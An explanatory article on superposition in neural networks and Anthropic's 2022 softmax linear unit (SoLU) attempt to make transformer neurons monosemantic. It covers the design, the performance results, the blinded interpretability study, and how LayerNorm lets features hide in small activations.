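# Superposition toy models and the attempt to build networks whose neurons each mean one thing

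## Neurons as the unit of analysis, 2020 to early 2022

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer trained neural networks, using the numbers inside a network to explain its computation in a way a person could follow. Superposition is a hypothesis from this field that a network can represent more properties of its input than it has dimensions by giving those properties directions that overlap slightly.

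Superposition, if it occurs, would make it harder to understand a network in the simplest way, which is one neuron at a time. In 2022 the interpretability team at Anthropic, an AI company, tried to redesign the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) so that each neuron would stand for one understandable thing. The same year the team showed that superposition occurs in very small networks. By October 2023 it had concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model's neurons fully interpretable. The attempt grew out of earlier work in which studying individual neurons had been strikingly successful in vision models but had then run into serious difficulty in language models.

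### Activations and neurons

A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers set by training, and its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Chris Olah compared the parameters to a compiled program and the activations to the program's variables. A reader can't understand the line `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight describes how strongly one activation affects another, so it is meaningful only if both activations are.

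The activations of a layer form a list of numbers, or vector, and there are far too many possible vectors to study one by one. Even a layer with only 500 activations, each either on or off, has 2^500 possible states, or about 10^150. But if the vector splits into 500 parts that each make sense alone, there are only 500 things to learn. People who reverse engineer ordinary software do the same when they divide a computer's memory into variables. Olah thought finding the equivalent parts of a neural network was arguably the central task of the field.

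In a transformer, text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the rest as a series of additions. Every layer reads the token's current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream. Layers of two kinds take turns. Attention layers move information from one token to another, while MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron") work on each token's vector separately:

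$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x), \qquad \text{output} = W_{\text{out}}\,a$$

The matrix W_in maps the residual vector x to a vector that is typically four times as long. The nonlinear activation function σ then acts on each entry separately. The simplest example is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W_out maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. The entries of a are the layer's neurons, so a model whose residual stream has 512 dimensions would typically have 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer.

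### Features, directions and privileged bases

Researchers hoped that neurons would correspond to features, but they have never quite agreed on what a feature is. The term usually means a property of the input that the network represents and a person could name, such as a curve, a car or the fact that a text is in French. Olah found this definition too centred on humans because it excludes any property for which people have no concept. He preferred to define features as the independent units into which a representation decomposes, or as the things to which a network would ideally devote a neuron if it had enough neurons. Some researchers count any function of the input as a feature. Olah objected that this would make a detector for cars and cats as good a feature as a detector for cars, although only the car detector seems to pick out something in the world.

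The working assumption is that a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. If feature i has direction W_i and strength x_i, the layer's activation vector is the sum x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + …. In a famous early example from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", as if one direction represented gender and another royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) noted in *Toy Models of Superposition* that only the step from features to activations is linear. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the input.

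A neuron is a direction too, one that runs along a single coordinate axis. Whether the axes are special depends on the architecture. Only linear operations, such as matrix multiplication and addition, surround a word embedding. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and apply the inverse M⁻¹ before anything uses the embeddings, the network computes the same function, even though the coordinates have changed. No axis is special in such a representation, so it is said to have a non-privileged basis. The residual stream also has a non-privileged basis.

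An activation function removes this freedom. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation changes the result because ReLU acts along particular axes. Those axes form a privileged basis, and the Anthropic team reserves the word "neuron" for them. It therefore makes sense to ask what the 300th entry of an MLP layer's activations responds to, but very little sense to ask the same about the 300th coordinate of the residual stream. A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

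### The curve detectors

The first good evidence that features line up with individual neurons came from vision. In 2020 the online journal Distill began publishing the Circuits thread, a series of articles in which a group then at OpenAI reverse-engineered InceptionV1, an image-classification network. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims, which they labelled speculative. They claimed that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits appear in different models. In practice, each direction was usually a single neuron.

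Their main example was a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each responding most strongly to a different orientation. Nobody had trained the network to find curves. Many researchers doubted that neurons like these detect what they seem to detect, so the group offered seven lines of evidence that these neurons detect curves.

Some of the evidence came from how the neurons behave. When the researchers optimised an image from scratch to excite a curve neuron, a curve appeared. The dataset photographs that excited the neuron most contained curves in the expected orientation. Drawings of curves also excited it, but straight lines and sharp corners did not excite it strongly. As the researchers rotated an image, one neuron in the family gradually stopped firing and its neighbour took over, so the family together covered all orientations.

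The rest of the evidence came from the weights. The connections into a curve detector show how it assembles a curve from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before. The neurons that receive its output detect things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals. Most persuasively, the group set every weight by hand according to its own account of the method, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that comparison over a range of radii and orientations.

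*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines one neuron, 3b:379, especially closely. The neuron fires in about 11 percent of cases. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the activations. Images that made the neuron fire strongly nearly always contained a curve, but those that made it fire weakly were more mixed. Weighted by how much each level of activation adds to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 percent. The team attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images, with some justification, since their visualisations revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The count alone would not convince a sceptic that the neuron detects only curves. The case for that rests on the agreement of seven quite different tests, and even then the team allowed that some rare second stimulus might also activate it.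 They had expected to study the family of ten neurons in a week, but it took months.

### Cat faces and car fronts

InceptionV1 also contains neurons that fit no single description. Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The images that Olah and colleagues optimised to excite this neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts as separate things, which suggests that it isn't responding to some subtle look that cats and cars share. They called such a neuron polysemantic, whereas a monosemantic neuron responds to only one feature.

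Polysemantic neurons undermine the method of interpreting a network by reading its weights. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can examine separately. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), which re-examined the same network with newer tools, describes these neurons as a roadblock for the original project.

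One circuit in InceptionV1 suggested that the mixing was not accidental. A middle-to-late layer contains a neuron that cleanly detects cars, responding to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such neuron. Instead, the car signal is spread over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, so the network mixes cars with other things after having separated them. Olah and colleagues explained this as a way to free neurons for other uses, since a later layer can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together. They named the phenomenon superposition.

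### Attention without MLP layers

By the end of 2021 Olah was at Anthropic, where he and new colleagues had turned to transformers. In the *Mathematical Framework* paper, Elhage and colleagues began with models of at most two layers that had attention but no MLP layers. When the attention pattern (which token draws on which) is fixed, everything else in such a model is linear. Multiplying out the matrices then expresses the network as a sum of paths from input tokens to output tokens. The intermediate activations no longer appear in the equations, so there is no need to interpret them.

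Researchers found induction heads, which are attention heads that look for the current token earlier in the text and copy the token that followed it. If "Potter" followed "Harry" once, an induction head raises the odds of "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. These heads worked even on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary knowledge of language doesn't help.

The trick fails for MLP layers because their activation function prevents multiplying everything out. These layers are too large to ignore, since they hold two-thirds of the combined parameters of the attention and MLP layers. With a residual stream of d dimensions, a standard attention layer has four d × d matrices, or 4d² parameters, while an MLP layer has two matrices of 4d² parameters each, or 8d² in total. Elhage and colleagues thought that less than the remaining third could be understood without the MLP layers,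 because many attention heads interact with them.

There were decent reasons to expect readable neurons. The activation function supplies a privileged basis, an MLP layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, which ought to relieve the crowding, and information can flow past the layer without going through it. But the team struggled even to form hypotheses about what most neurons did, except about 5 percent of the way into the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In *Softmax Linear Units*, the paper that reports the redesign, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) said they had made very little progress on the first MLP layer of any model "despite significant effort", and judged polysemanticity especially severe in language models. In February 2023, Olah added a note to the 2021 paper saying he was relieved that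 an outside group, Black and colleagues, had found significant evidence of the same thing.

### The superposition hypothesis

Polysemanticity is the observation that a neuron responds to several unrelated things, and superposition is one possible explanation. Another is that the neuron tracks a real property that humans have not thought of. A third is that the features don't line up with the neuron axes. For example, a layer might have two neurons and two features, cats and cars, whose directions are at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes. Both neurons would respond to both features and so be polysemantic, but a rotation would give each feature its own axis. Later experiments did produce polysemantic neurons without superposition. If superposition is the cause, no rotation can give every feature its own axis, because the layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

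The superposition hypothesis assumes that a great many features are worth representing and that each is sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. If so, a small network can roughly imitate a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron, because high-dimensional spaces have room for very many directions that are almost perpendicular.

If u and v are random unit vectors in m dimensions, and the axes are turned so that v lies along the first, then the cosine of the angle between them is u₁, the first coordinate of u. The squares of u's m coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average. So u₁² is 1/m on average, and the cosine has a typical size of 1/√m. For m = 512 this is about 0.044, which corresponds to an angle about 2.5 degrees from a right angle.

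How many directions fit if no pair may have a cosine larger than some tolerance ε, in either sign? A standard bound says that a random pair breaks the tolerance with probability at most 2e^(−mε²/2). N random directions form fewer than N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of offending pairs is below N²e^(−mε²/2). As long as that quantity is no more than 1, some set of N directions has no offending pair at all, and this holds for N up to

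$$N = e^{m\varepsilon^2/4}$$

The guaranteed number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension m. With ε = 0.3 and m = 512, the formula guarantees about 100,000 directions, and doubling m squares that number, to about ten billion. The exponent also depends on the tolerance ε. At ε = 0.1, the formula guarantees fewer than four directions in 512 dimensions, even though 512 exactly perpendicular ones exist. At this size, the argument guarantees enormous numbers only if the network can tolerate some overlaps several times larger than the typical overlap between random directions.

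Overlap also causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active as well. If k other features are active at full strength in m dimensions and the overlaps are random, the errors partly cancel and come to about √(k/m). In 512 dimensions, five active features produce an error of about 0.1 on a signal of size 1. A hundred produce an error of about 0.44, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature is present. Sparsity is therefore important because it keeps k small.

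A precedent for all this existed in work on word meanings. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, asked what an embedding does with a word like "tie", which can be a piece of clothing, a drawn match or a physical act. Their answer was that the senses lie in "linear superposition":

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie1}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{tie2}} + \alpha_3 v_{\text{tie3}} + \cdots$$

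Each v on the right is the vector that one sense would have if it were a separate word, and in their theory its weight is the share of the word's occurrences that carry that sense. To test this, they fused pairs of unrelated words into artificial words, trained new vectors for them, and compared these with the predicted sums. The cosine similarity was about 0.9 with ten fused pairs and still above 0.7 with 30,000, enough to replace about 90 percent of the vocabulary. Two random vectors in the same 300 dimensions would typically have a cosine similarity of 0.06.

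The equation alone is not enough to identify the senses of "tie", because infinitely many sets of vectors add up to its vector. Arora and colleagues narrowed them down with sparse coding, which looks for one set of directions, shared by all words, such that each word's vector is approximately a sum of a few of them. About 2,000 directions worked best, with at most five per word. For "tie", the method returned one direction close to "trousers" and "blouse", another close to "scoreline" and "goalless", and another close to "wires" and "cables". It also returned one close to "operatic" and "soprano", which the researchers counted as a mistake.

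Years before the Anthropic work, researchers had recovered many more meaningful directions from trained word embeddings than the embeddings had dimensions. The case is not quite the same, because word embeddings have no privileged basis and therefore no neurons. The vector for "tie" is also a fixed summary that combines all the word's senses, whereas a transformer's activations change with every input.

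In networks that have neurons, there was little evidence for superposition before 2022 beyond the cars and dogs example from InceptionV1. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this lack of evidence and said that people in the field often treated superposition as the default explanation because it seemed more compelling than the alternatives. The 2020 essay had already suggested two ways of dealing with polysemantic neurons, which were to unfold a trained network into pure features or to train networks that never became polysemantic. The Anthropic team tried the training route first, on the intuition that avoiding superposition would be easier than undoing it. If the hypothesis was right, a network without superposition would represent fewer features and should therefore predict text less well.

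## The softmax linear unit of June 2022: design and results

The Anthropic team published its redesign on 27 June 2022. It changed only the transformer's MLP layers. The team gave them a new activation function, the softmax linear unit (SoLU), and later added one normalisation step because the first version predicted text noticeably worse.

### Choosing a network that is easier to read

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that people who study neural networks can choose the architecture, while someone who reverse engineers a commercial program has to work with the program as it is. They compared themselves to hardware designers, because a program can be easier to decipher if it runs on a processor with special instructions for the job. Many architectures might perform about equally well but differ greatly in how hard they are to reverse engineer, in which case researchers could pick one that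 is easier to understand.

The team wanted to make language models easier to understand, but assumed that understanding any of them would still be a major undertaking. They did not expect anyone to understand their model at a glance. Some earlier "interpretable" models offer guarantees of that kind, for example that raising a certain input never lowers the output.

They also wanted to do this without making the model worse. Replacing a neural network with a linear regression would make it perfectly interpretable but nearly useless. Even a modest loss of quality would be a problem, because the largest language models already cost millions of dollars to train, and a company that adopted a weaker design would have to spend millions more to recover the lost quality. The team thought companies would refuse, however large the gain in interpretability.

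Nobody had designed the standard MLP layer with polysemanticity in mind, so many ideas for reducing it were untried. SoLU combines three properties that the team expected to help.

Activation sparsity means that few neurons are active on any one input. A feature in superposition is typically spread across several neurons and activates them together, so a layer with few active neurons has little room for such features. There was some precedent for expecting sparsity to produce readable units, because neuroscientists who modelled the primary visual cortex with sparse coding had obtained clear components, such as filters for edges at a particular angle.

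Lateral inhibition, also a term from neuroscience, means that an active neuron suppresses the neurons around it. This makes it harder to represent a feature as a pattern across many neurons, because those neurons suppress one another.

A function is superlinear if its output grows faster than its input. Suppose two features contribute positive inputs a and b to the same neuron. ReLU passes positive inputs through unchanged, so when both features occur, the neuron's output is the sum of the outputs each would produce alone. With a superlinear function f, the output f(a + b) is larger than f(a) + f(b). *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues, 2025) describes such a neuron as overreacting, which makes it harder for the network to tell the two features apart. The problem doesn't arise if each feature has its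 own neuron, so training favors separating them.

### From GeLU to SoLU

Many transformers use an activation function called GeLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, derived it from a random procedure. Multiply a neuron's input x by 1 with probability Φ(x) and by 0 otherwise, where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal random number is no greater than x. The average result is xΦ(x), and that is GeLU. A close approximation is

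$$\text{GeLU}(x) \approx x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid works as a gate that opens gradually from 0 to 1 as a neuron's input rises. The neuron passes on almost all of a large positive input and almost none of a large negative one. Each neuron's gate depends only on that neuron's own input.

The softmax function extends the sigmoid from two options to many. It converts a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with larger numbers receiving disproportionately larger shares. For the two numbers z and 0, the share of z is e^z / (e^z + 1), which is the same thing as sigmoid(z). Elhage and colleagues dropped the factor 1.7 and replaced the sigmoid with a softmax over the whole layer:

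$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

SoLU gates each neuron by comparing it with all the others in the layer, whereas GeLU in effect compares it with a fixed zero. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes the result as competition among neurons. The superlinearity comes from the numerator, x·e^x, which grows by a factor of about 5.4 when x rises from 1 to 2.

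A layer with four neurons is enough to show the effect. The team worked out approximate outputs for the first three of these inputs. The fourth, (2, 2, 2, 2), is a fairer comparison with (4, 0, 0, 0) because both vectors have length 4.

| Input | After GeLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (4.00, 0.84, 4.00, 0.84) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (4.00, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
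| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.84, 0.84, 0.84, 0.84) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (1.95, 1.95, 1.95, 1.95) | (0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50) |

In the first row, SoLU reduces the two small values almost to zero because the other two are much larger, while GeLU leaves the small values nearly intact. The second and fourth rows show why SoLU should favour features that line up with neurons. A vector concentrated on one neuron keeps about 95 percent of its length, but an equally long vector spread over four neurons keeps only a quarter. A vector spread evenly over n neurons, with nothing else active, would shrink by a factor of n.

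The first row also shows a drawback of SoLU. The two 4s could come from monosemantic neurons whose features happen to occur together, and SoLU would still roughly halve both. It therefore discourages any simultaneous activity, not just superposition.

Real layers have thousands of neurons, so a neuron's input must exceed the others by a much wider margin for SoLU to preserve most of its value. In a layer with 2,048 neurons where all the others have input 0, a neuron with input 4 keeps less than 3 percent of its value, because the softmax gives some weight even to neurons with input 0. With input 10, it keeps just over 90 percent. Training can adjust the weights to make the inputs larger.

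### What it cost

In the team's first experiments, SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but the models predicted text considerably worse. They performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis predicts roughly this result, but the result doesn't prove the hypothesis, since a new activation function can perform badly for more ordinary reasons, such as producing activations of a size that makes training harder.

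The team had that second possibility in mind when it added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts a vector's mean and rescales the vector to a standard size. The complete function became

$$f(x) = \text{LN}(x \cdot \text{softmax}(x))$$

The extra LayerNorm removed the performance penalty, though the team came to believe that it did so partly by letting superposition back in through small activations. The researchers studied neurons using their values before this LayerNorm was applied.

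To test whether the repaired version matched a standard transformer, the researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in the activation function and the added LayerNorm. The smallest models had one layer and about 10 million parameters, and the largest had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. The standard models resembled OpenAI's large language model GPT-3.

The main measure was cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. Small differences in loss are hard to interpret, so the team translated them into model size. A SoLU model with 1 billion parameters that matched the loss of a baseline with 2 billion would count as performing at 2 times its size. By this measure, every SoLU model performed at between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the largest at 1.01 times. The losses were between 1.6 and 3, and in most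 cases the SoLU model and its baseline differed by at most about 0.01. A difference of 0.01 means the probability given to the correct token typically changes by about 1 percent of its value.

A good average can hide a weakness in a particular skill, so the team also ran seven standard tests, covering areas such as general knowledge, commonsense reasoning and arithmetic. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual trivia, but there was no systematic difference overall. Training took less than 1 percent longer. The team took the baseline's training settings from earlier work and did not tune them for SoLU, so if anything the comparison probably favoured the baseline.

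The larger models differ slightly from the formula because their MLP layers were too big for a single processor. The softmax and the LayerNorm each ran over separate groups of neurons, so a neuron competed only with others in its group. Informal experiments suggested this made little difference to performance or interpretability.

The two kinds of model could score equally and still contain different information internally. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* by "stitching" models together. They connected the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a linear map, trained only that map, and measured the hybrid's loss. They used public models that Neel Nanda had trained, with three or four layers and at most 13 million parameters.

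Brown and colleagues found that feeding SoLU activations into a GeLU model raised the loss more than the reverse at every layer they tried. Joining a SoLU model to itself worked better than joining a GeLU model to itself, so the difference wasn't simply because SoLU models are harder to join. They suggested that GeLU layers may hold strictly more useful information, and conjectured that SoLU reduces the layers' capacity. If they are right, SoLU has a drawback that doesn't show up in the final loss. But their largest model was nearly 4,000 times smaller than Anthropic's, and they warned that the result might not hold for larger models.

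SoLU has sometimes greatly reduced the accuracy of image classifiers, even with LayerNorm. Hollard and colleagues added both to several compact architectures and trained them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Accuracy fell by nearly 50 percent in designs based on MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, but by only about 1 percent in one based on ConvNeXt. They concluded that the MobileNet designs rely on interference between features. That may be right, but the placement of SoLU could also have caused the drop, because they applied it to each block's entire output just before it rejoined the residual stream, whereas Anthropic had applied it to the hidden neurons. The result is mainly a reason not to assume that the "no loss of performance" found with one placement in one kind of network holds for others.

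### The blinded study

Elhage and colleagues then checked whether the neurons had become easier to interpret. Doing this rigorously takes a long time, as the months spent on ten curve detectors had shown. To cover hundreds of neurons, they settled for a weaker test of whether a person could find a plausible interpretation of a neuron within a minute or two.

For each neuron, a rater saw about 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens on which the neuron fired strongly. Shades of red marked how strongly it fired on each token. The rater spent 1 to 2 minutes on the snippets and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music, explained at least 80 percent of the strongest firings.

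The study covered models with 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers. At each size, the raters judged 60 neurons from the baseline and 60 from the SoLU model, 600 in all. To separate the effects of SoLU and the extra LayerNorm, they also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer control model that had only the LayerNorm. The neurons appeared in random order, and the raters did not know which model each one came from.

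The raters were three of the paper's authors, Nelson Elhage, Tristan Hume and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Blinding made it harder for them to favor their own design, but may not have prevented it completely. SoLU suppresses weak activations, so snippets from a SoLU model may have contained fewer faint red marks, and a rater who knew the function well might sometimes have guessed which model a snippet came from.

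| Model | Baseline neurons marked interpretable | SoLU neurons marked interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35 percent | about 60 percent |
| 64 layers | 33 percent | 42 percent |

For models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons by about 25 percentage points, to about 1.7 times the share in the comparison models. In samples of 60 neurons per model, that is roughly 15 more interpretable neurons for SoLU. If the two models were equally interpretable, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one comparison in a hundred. The team found a similar gap at four model sizes, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it.

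The evidence is much weaker at 64 layers, where about 25 of 60 neurons (42 percent) were interpretable with SoLU and about 20 of 60 (33 percent) without it. Two equally interpretable models would show a gap at least that large in SoLU's favour about one time in five, so the study can't establish that SoLU helped at all in the largest model. It also can't show very precisely how much of the benefit disappeared, because a sample of 60 is compatible with a moderate gain too.

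Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit had shrunk, but they offered two guesses. The first was that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which would still be interpretable but would take a rater more than two minutes to recognise. The team's impression was that the 64-layer model did represent more sophisticated things. However, harder concepts would be expected to make the baseline model's neurons harder to read too, and the baseline barely declined at 64 layers. The second guess was that something about very deep models, or how they train, weakens SoLU's effect. That would be worse news, because the models that matter most for safety tend to be the largest. The team concluded that researchers should test interpretability ideas on the biggest models available.

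The control model scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model of the same depth. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the added LayerNorm rather than SoLU, although 60 neurons are too few to estimate how much.

The raters also disagreed about the size of the effect. All three found about 60 percent of SoLU neurons interpretable, but for the baseline two of them found about 40 percent and the third only about 20 percent. When they discussed this after the unblinding, they found that the third rater had been less willing to ignore small activations. The true effect might therefore be larger under a stricter definition of interpretability, but the team hesitated to conclude this. Their caution was reasonable, because a rater who penalises small activations will prefer a function that suppresses them, whether or not the underlying features are any cleaner.

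In the quick test, a rater may miss a simple rule that would have emerged with more time, or see a rule that isn't quite right because the snippets contained few counterexamples. If a neuron fired on some mentions of music and ignored others, the rater would see the ignored ones only if they happened to be in the same snippet as one that made it fire. The raters also judged only strong firings, and the team later lost confidence in the measure for that reason.

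Other researchers nonetheless found SoLU models convenient to study. *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which presents an algorithm for interpreting neurons automatically, used a six-layer SoLU model with 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, on the grounds that its neurons were easier to interpret.

### What the team found inside

Besides counting neurons, the team explored them unsystematically and did not compare what they found with ordinary models. They reported that they had been unable to make most of these discoveries before they had SoLU.

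The most solid examples come from a one-layer model, where researchers can guess a neuron's purpose from the text that activates it and then check whether its effects on the output fit. With only one layer, a neuron's output goes directly into the scores for the next token, apart from a complication due to LayerNorm. Multiplying the neuron's output weights by the matrix that produces those scores therefore shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely.

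One neuron fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Its output weights raised the probability of tokens with random-looking mixtures of capital and lowercase letters, and lowered the probability of common English words. Together these amount to a readable rule that base64 text is probably followed by more base64. Other neurons responded to text in capitals, or to a number followed by a comma, as in "4,500".

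Even by the quick test, around 40 percent of the neurons in Elhage and colleagues' small SoLU models remained uninterpretable. Their claim that they could now reverse engineer a complete one-layer transformer, rather than only models without MLP layers, was therefore optimistic.

In larger models, neurons near the input often joined tokens into meaningful units. A tokeniser may split "Trending" into "Trend" and "ing", and one early neuron fired on "ing" only when it completed that word. Others distinguished identical tokens in different contexts. Separate neurons responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of the three fired on the English verb. Different neurons also responded to "<" in Python code, in web markup and in the logs of IRC, an internet chat system. The team called this de-tokenization. These neurons impressed the researchers most, because they had previously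 been stuck on the early layers and could now easily understand many of the neurons there.

Neurons near the output often did the reverse, splitting a word back into tokens. To write "stragglers", a model has to produce "st", "rag" and "glers" in order. One neuron in the last layer fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag". Another fired on "n" and raised the probability of "app", which helped to write "nappies". Such a neuron works like an extra entry in the model's vocabulary that is available only after certain earlier tokens.

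The middle layers contained more abstract neurons. One fired only on numbers of people, whether written as digits or words. Another seemed to help with reading the columns of tables drawn in plain text characters. The team also noticed neurons for famous people and geographic regions, similar to those other researchers had found in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.

This division of labour may not be unique to SoLU. Brown and colleagues compared activations in several ordinary language models from the Pythia family and found that the early layers were very similar across models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters. They suggested that a shared need to join up tokens was a plausible reason. They did not examine individual neurons, so this is at best a hint that SoLU revealed a structure that ordinary transformers also have.

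When the team compared models of different sizes, it saw what it called neuron splitting. A small model might have a single neuron for hexadecimal, the base-16 notation common in computing, while a larger model had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". A neuron for English-looking tokens in German text also split into neurons for individual tokens, including "die". A neuron can therefore follow one clear rule in a small model and still cover what a larger model represents as several features. Researchers can't use the 80 percent test to determine whether "hexadecimal" is one feature or sixteen.

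Splitting also means that the number of things to interpret grows with the model. GPT-3 already has millions of neurons, and even if teams of contractors labelled every one, nobody could hold all the labels in mind. The team thought that grouping neurons into families might shorten the list. Many early neurons followed the pattern "token X in language Y", so one description with two blanks could cover many of them. In vision models, similar families of rotated or mirrored detectors had simplified some circuits by up to a factor of 50. It was still unclear whether language models contain enough regularity of this kind, and the team considered scale one of the major open problems in interpreting transformers.

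## How features stayed hidden behind the softmax linear unit

SoLU models matched the performance of ordinary transformers only after the Anthropic team added an extra LayerNorm directly after the activation function, but that LayerNorm undoes much of the suppression SoLU was designed to produce. Elhage and colleagues explained this in the same paper that announced the more readable neurons, and they suspected that many features were still present but harder to see than before.

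### Why the softmax cancels out

If μ is the mean of a layer's activations and σ is their standard deviation, the formula for LayerNorm is

$$\text{LN}(y)_i = \frac{y_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

In practice LayerNorm also rescales and shifts each neuron by learned amounts, but this makes no difference to the argument. If we multiply every activation by the same positive number α, the mean and the standard deviation change by the same factor, so α cancels:

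$$\text{LN}(\alpha y)_i = \frac{\alpha y_i - \alpha\mu}{\alpha\sigma} = \text{LN}(y)_i$$

The softmax in SoLU divides by Z, the sum of e^(x_j) over the whole layer. Every neuron in the layer has the same Z, so dividing by Z amounts to multiplying the whole vector by one positive number. LayerNorm therefore removes it:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x)) = \text{LN}\!\left(\frac{x \cdot e^{x}}{Z}\right) = \text{LN}(x \cdot e^{x})$$

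The neurons were supposed to compete through the softmax denominator Z, since a large input to any neuron raises Z and lowers every other neuron's share. But the LayerNorm that follows cancels Z's effect on the model's output. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one could train a model with x·e^x and switch to SoLU afterwards, and only the activations before the LayerNorm would change, apart from numerical error. The raters in the blinded study saw those pre-LayerNorm activations.

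An imaginary layer of eight neurons shows what this means for a feature spread over several of them. The figures are calculated for illustration and are not results from the paper.

| Input | Length before SoLU | Length after SoLU | Length after LayerNorm | Values after LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | about 3.5 | √8, about 2.8 | 2.65 once, −0.38 seven times |
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | about 0.37 | √8, about 2.8 | 1 four times, −1 four times |

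The concentrated vector starts out twice as long as the spread one. After SoLU it is nearly ten times as long as the spread one, and then LayerNorm makes their lengths equal. Dividing by the standard deviation brings the average squared value to 1, so every vector leaves this layer with a length of √8 unless all its values were the same. LayerNorm therefore restores the spread feature, which SoLU had almost erased, to full strength before it reaches the next matrix.

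### Two tiers of features

The combined function still differs from an ordinary activation function. The factor x·e^x grows much faster than x, and LayerNorm adds some competition of its own, because a very active neuron raises the standard deviation that LayerNorm divides the others by.

Suppose a concentrated feature and a spread feature occur together on different neurons of the imaginary layer, giving the input (4, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). After SoLU and LayerNorm, the four neurons that carry the spread feature are only about 0.04 above the three inactive ones. When such a feature occurred alone, the gap was 2, about fifty times as large.

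Elhage and colleagues hypothesized that SoLU creates something like two tiers of features. Features that line up with a neuron dominate the layer whenever any is present. The rest are represented by small activations spread over many neurons, and they have a large effect only when no neuron-aligned feature is active, because LayerNorm then scales the small activations up. The team called this smuggling superposition through the activation function.

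To look for smuggling, the researchers collected text that activated neurons at many different levels, not just the text that activated them most. They then compared the examples before and after the LayerNorm. They had the strong impression that neurons that seemed to have a clear meaning responded to much more unrelated text after the LayerNorm, especially when they were only slightly active.

One author then checked this more carefully on a single neuron, which responded to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they described body parts, as in "left arm". He sorted about a thousand examples by hand, some taken before the LayerNorm and some after, by whether they fitted that description. Unrelated text was much more common at low activations after the LayerNorm than before it.

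The team acknowledged that the check was informal and unblinded, but considered the effect too striking to be an artefact. More seriously, the sorting can't show what the weak activations do. They might carry features the model needs, or they might be meaningless noise, which LayerNorm would also amplify whenever nothing in the layer was strongly active. A more direct test would be to set the weak activations to zero and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

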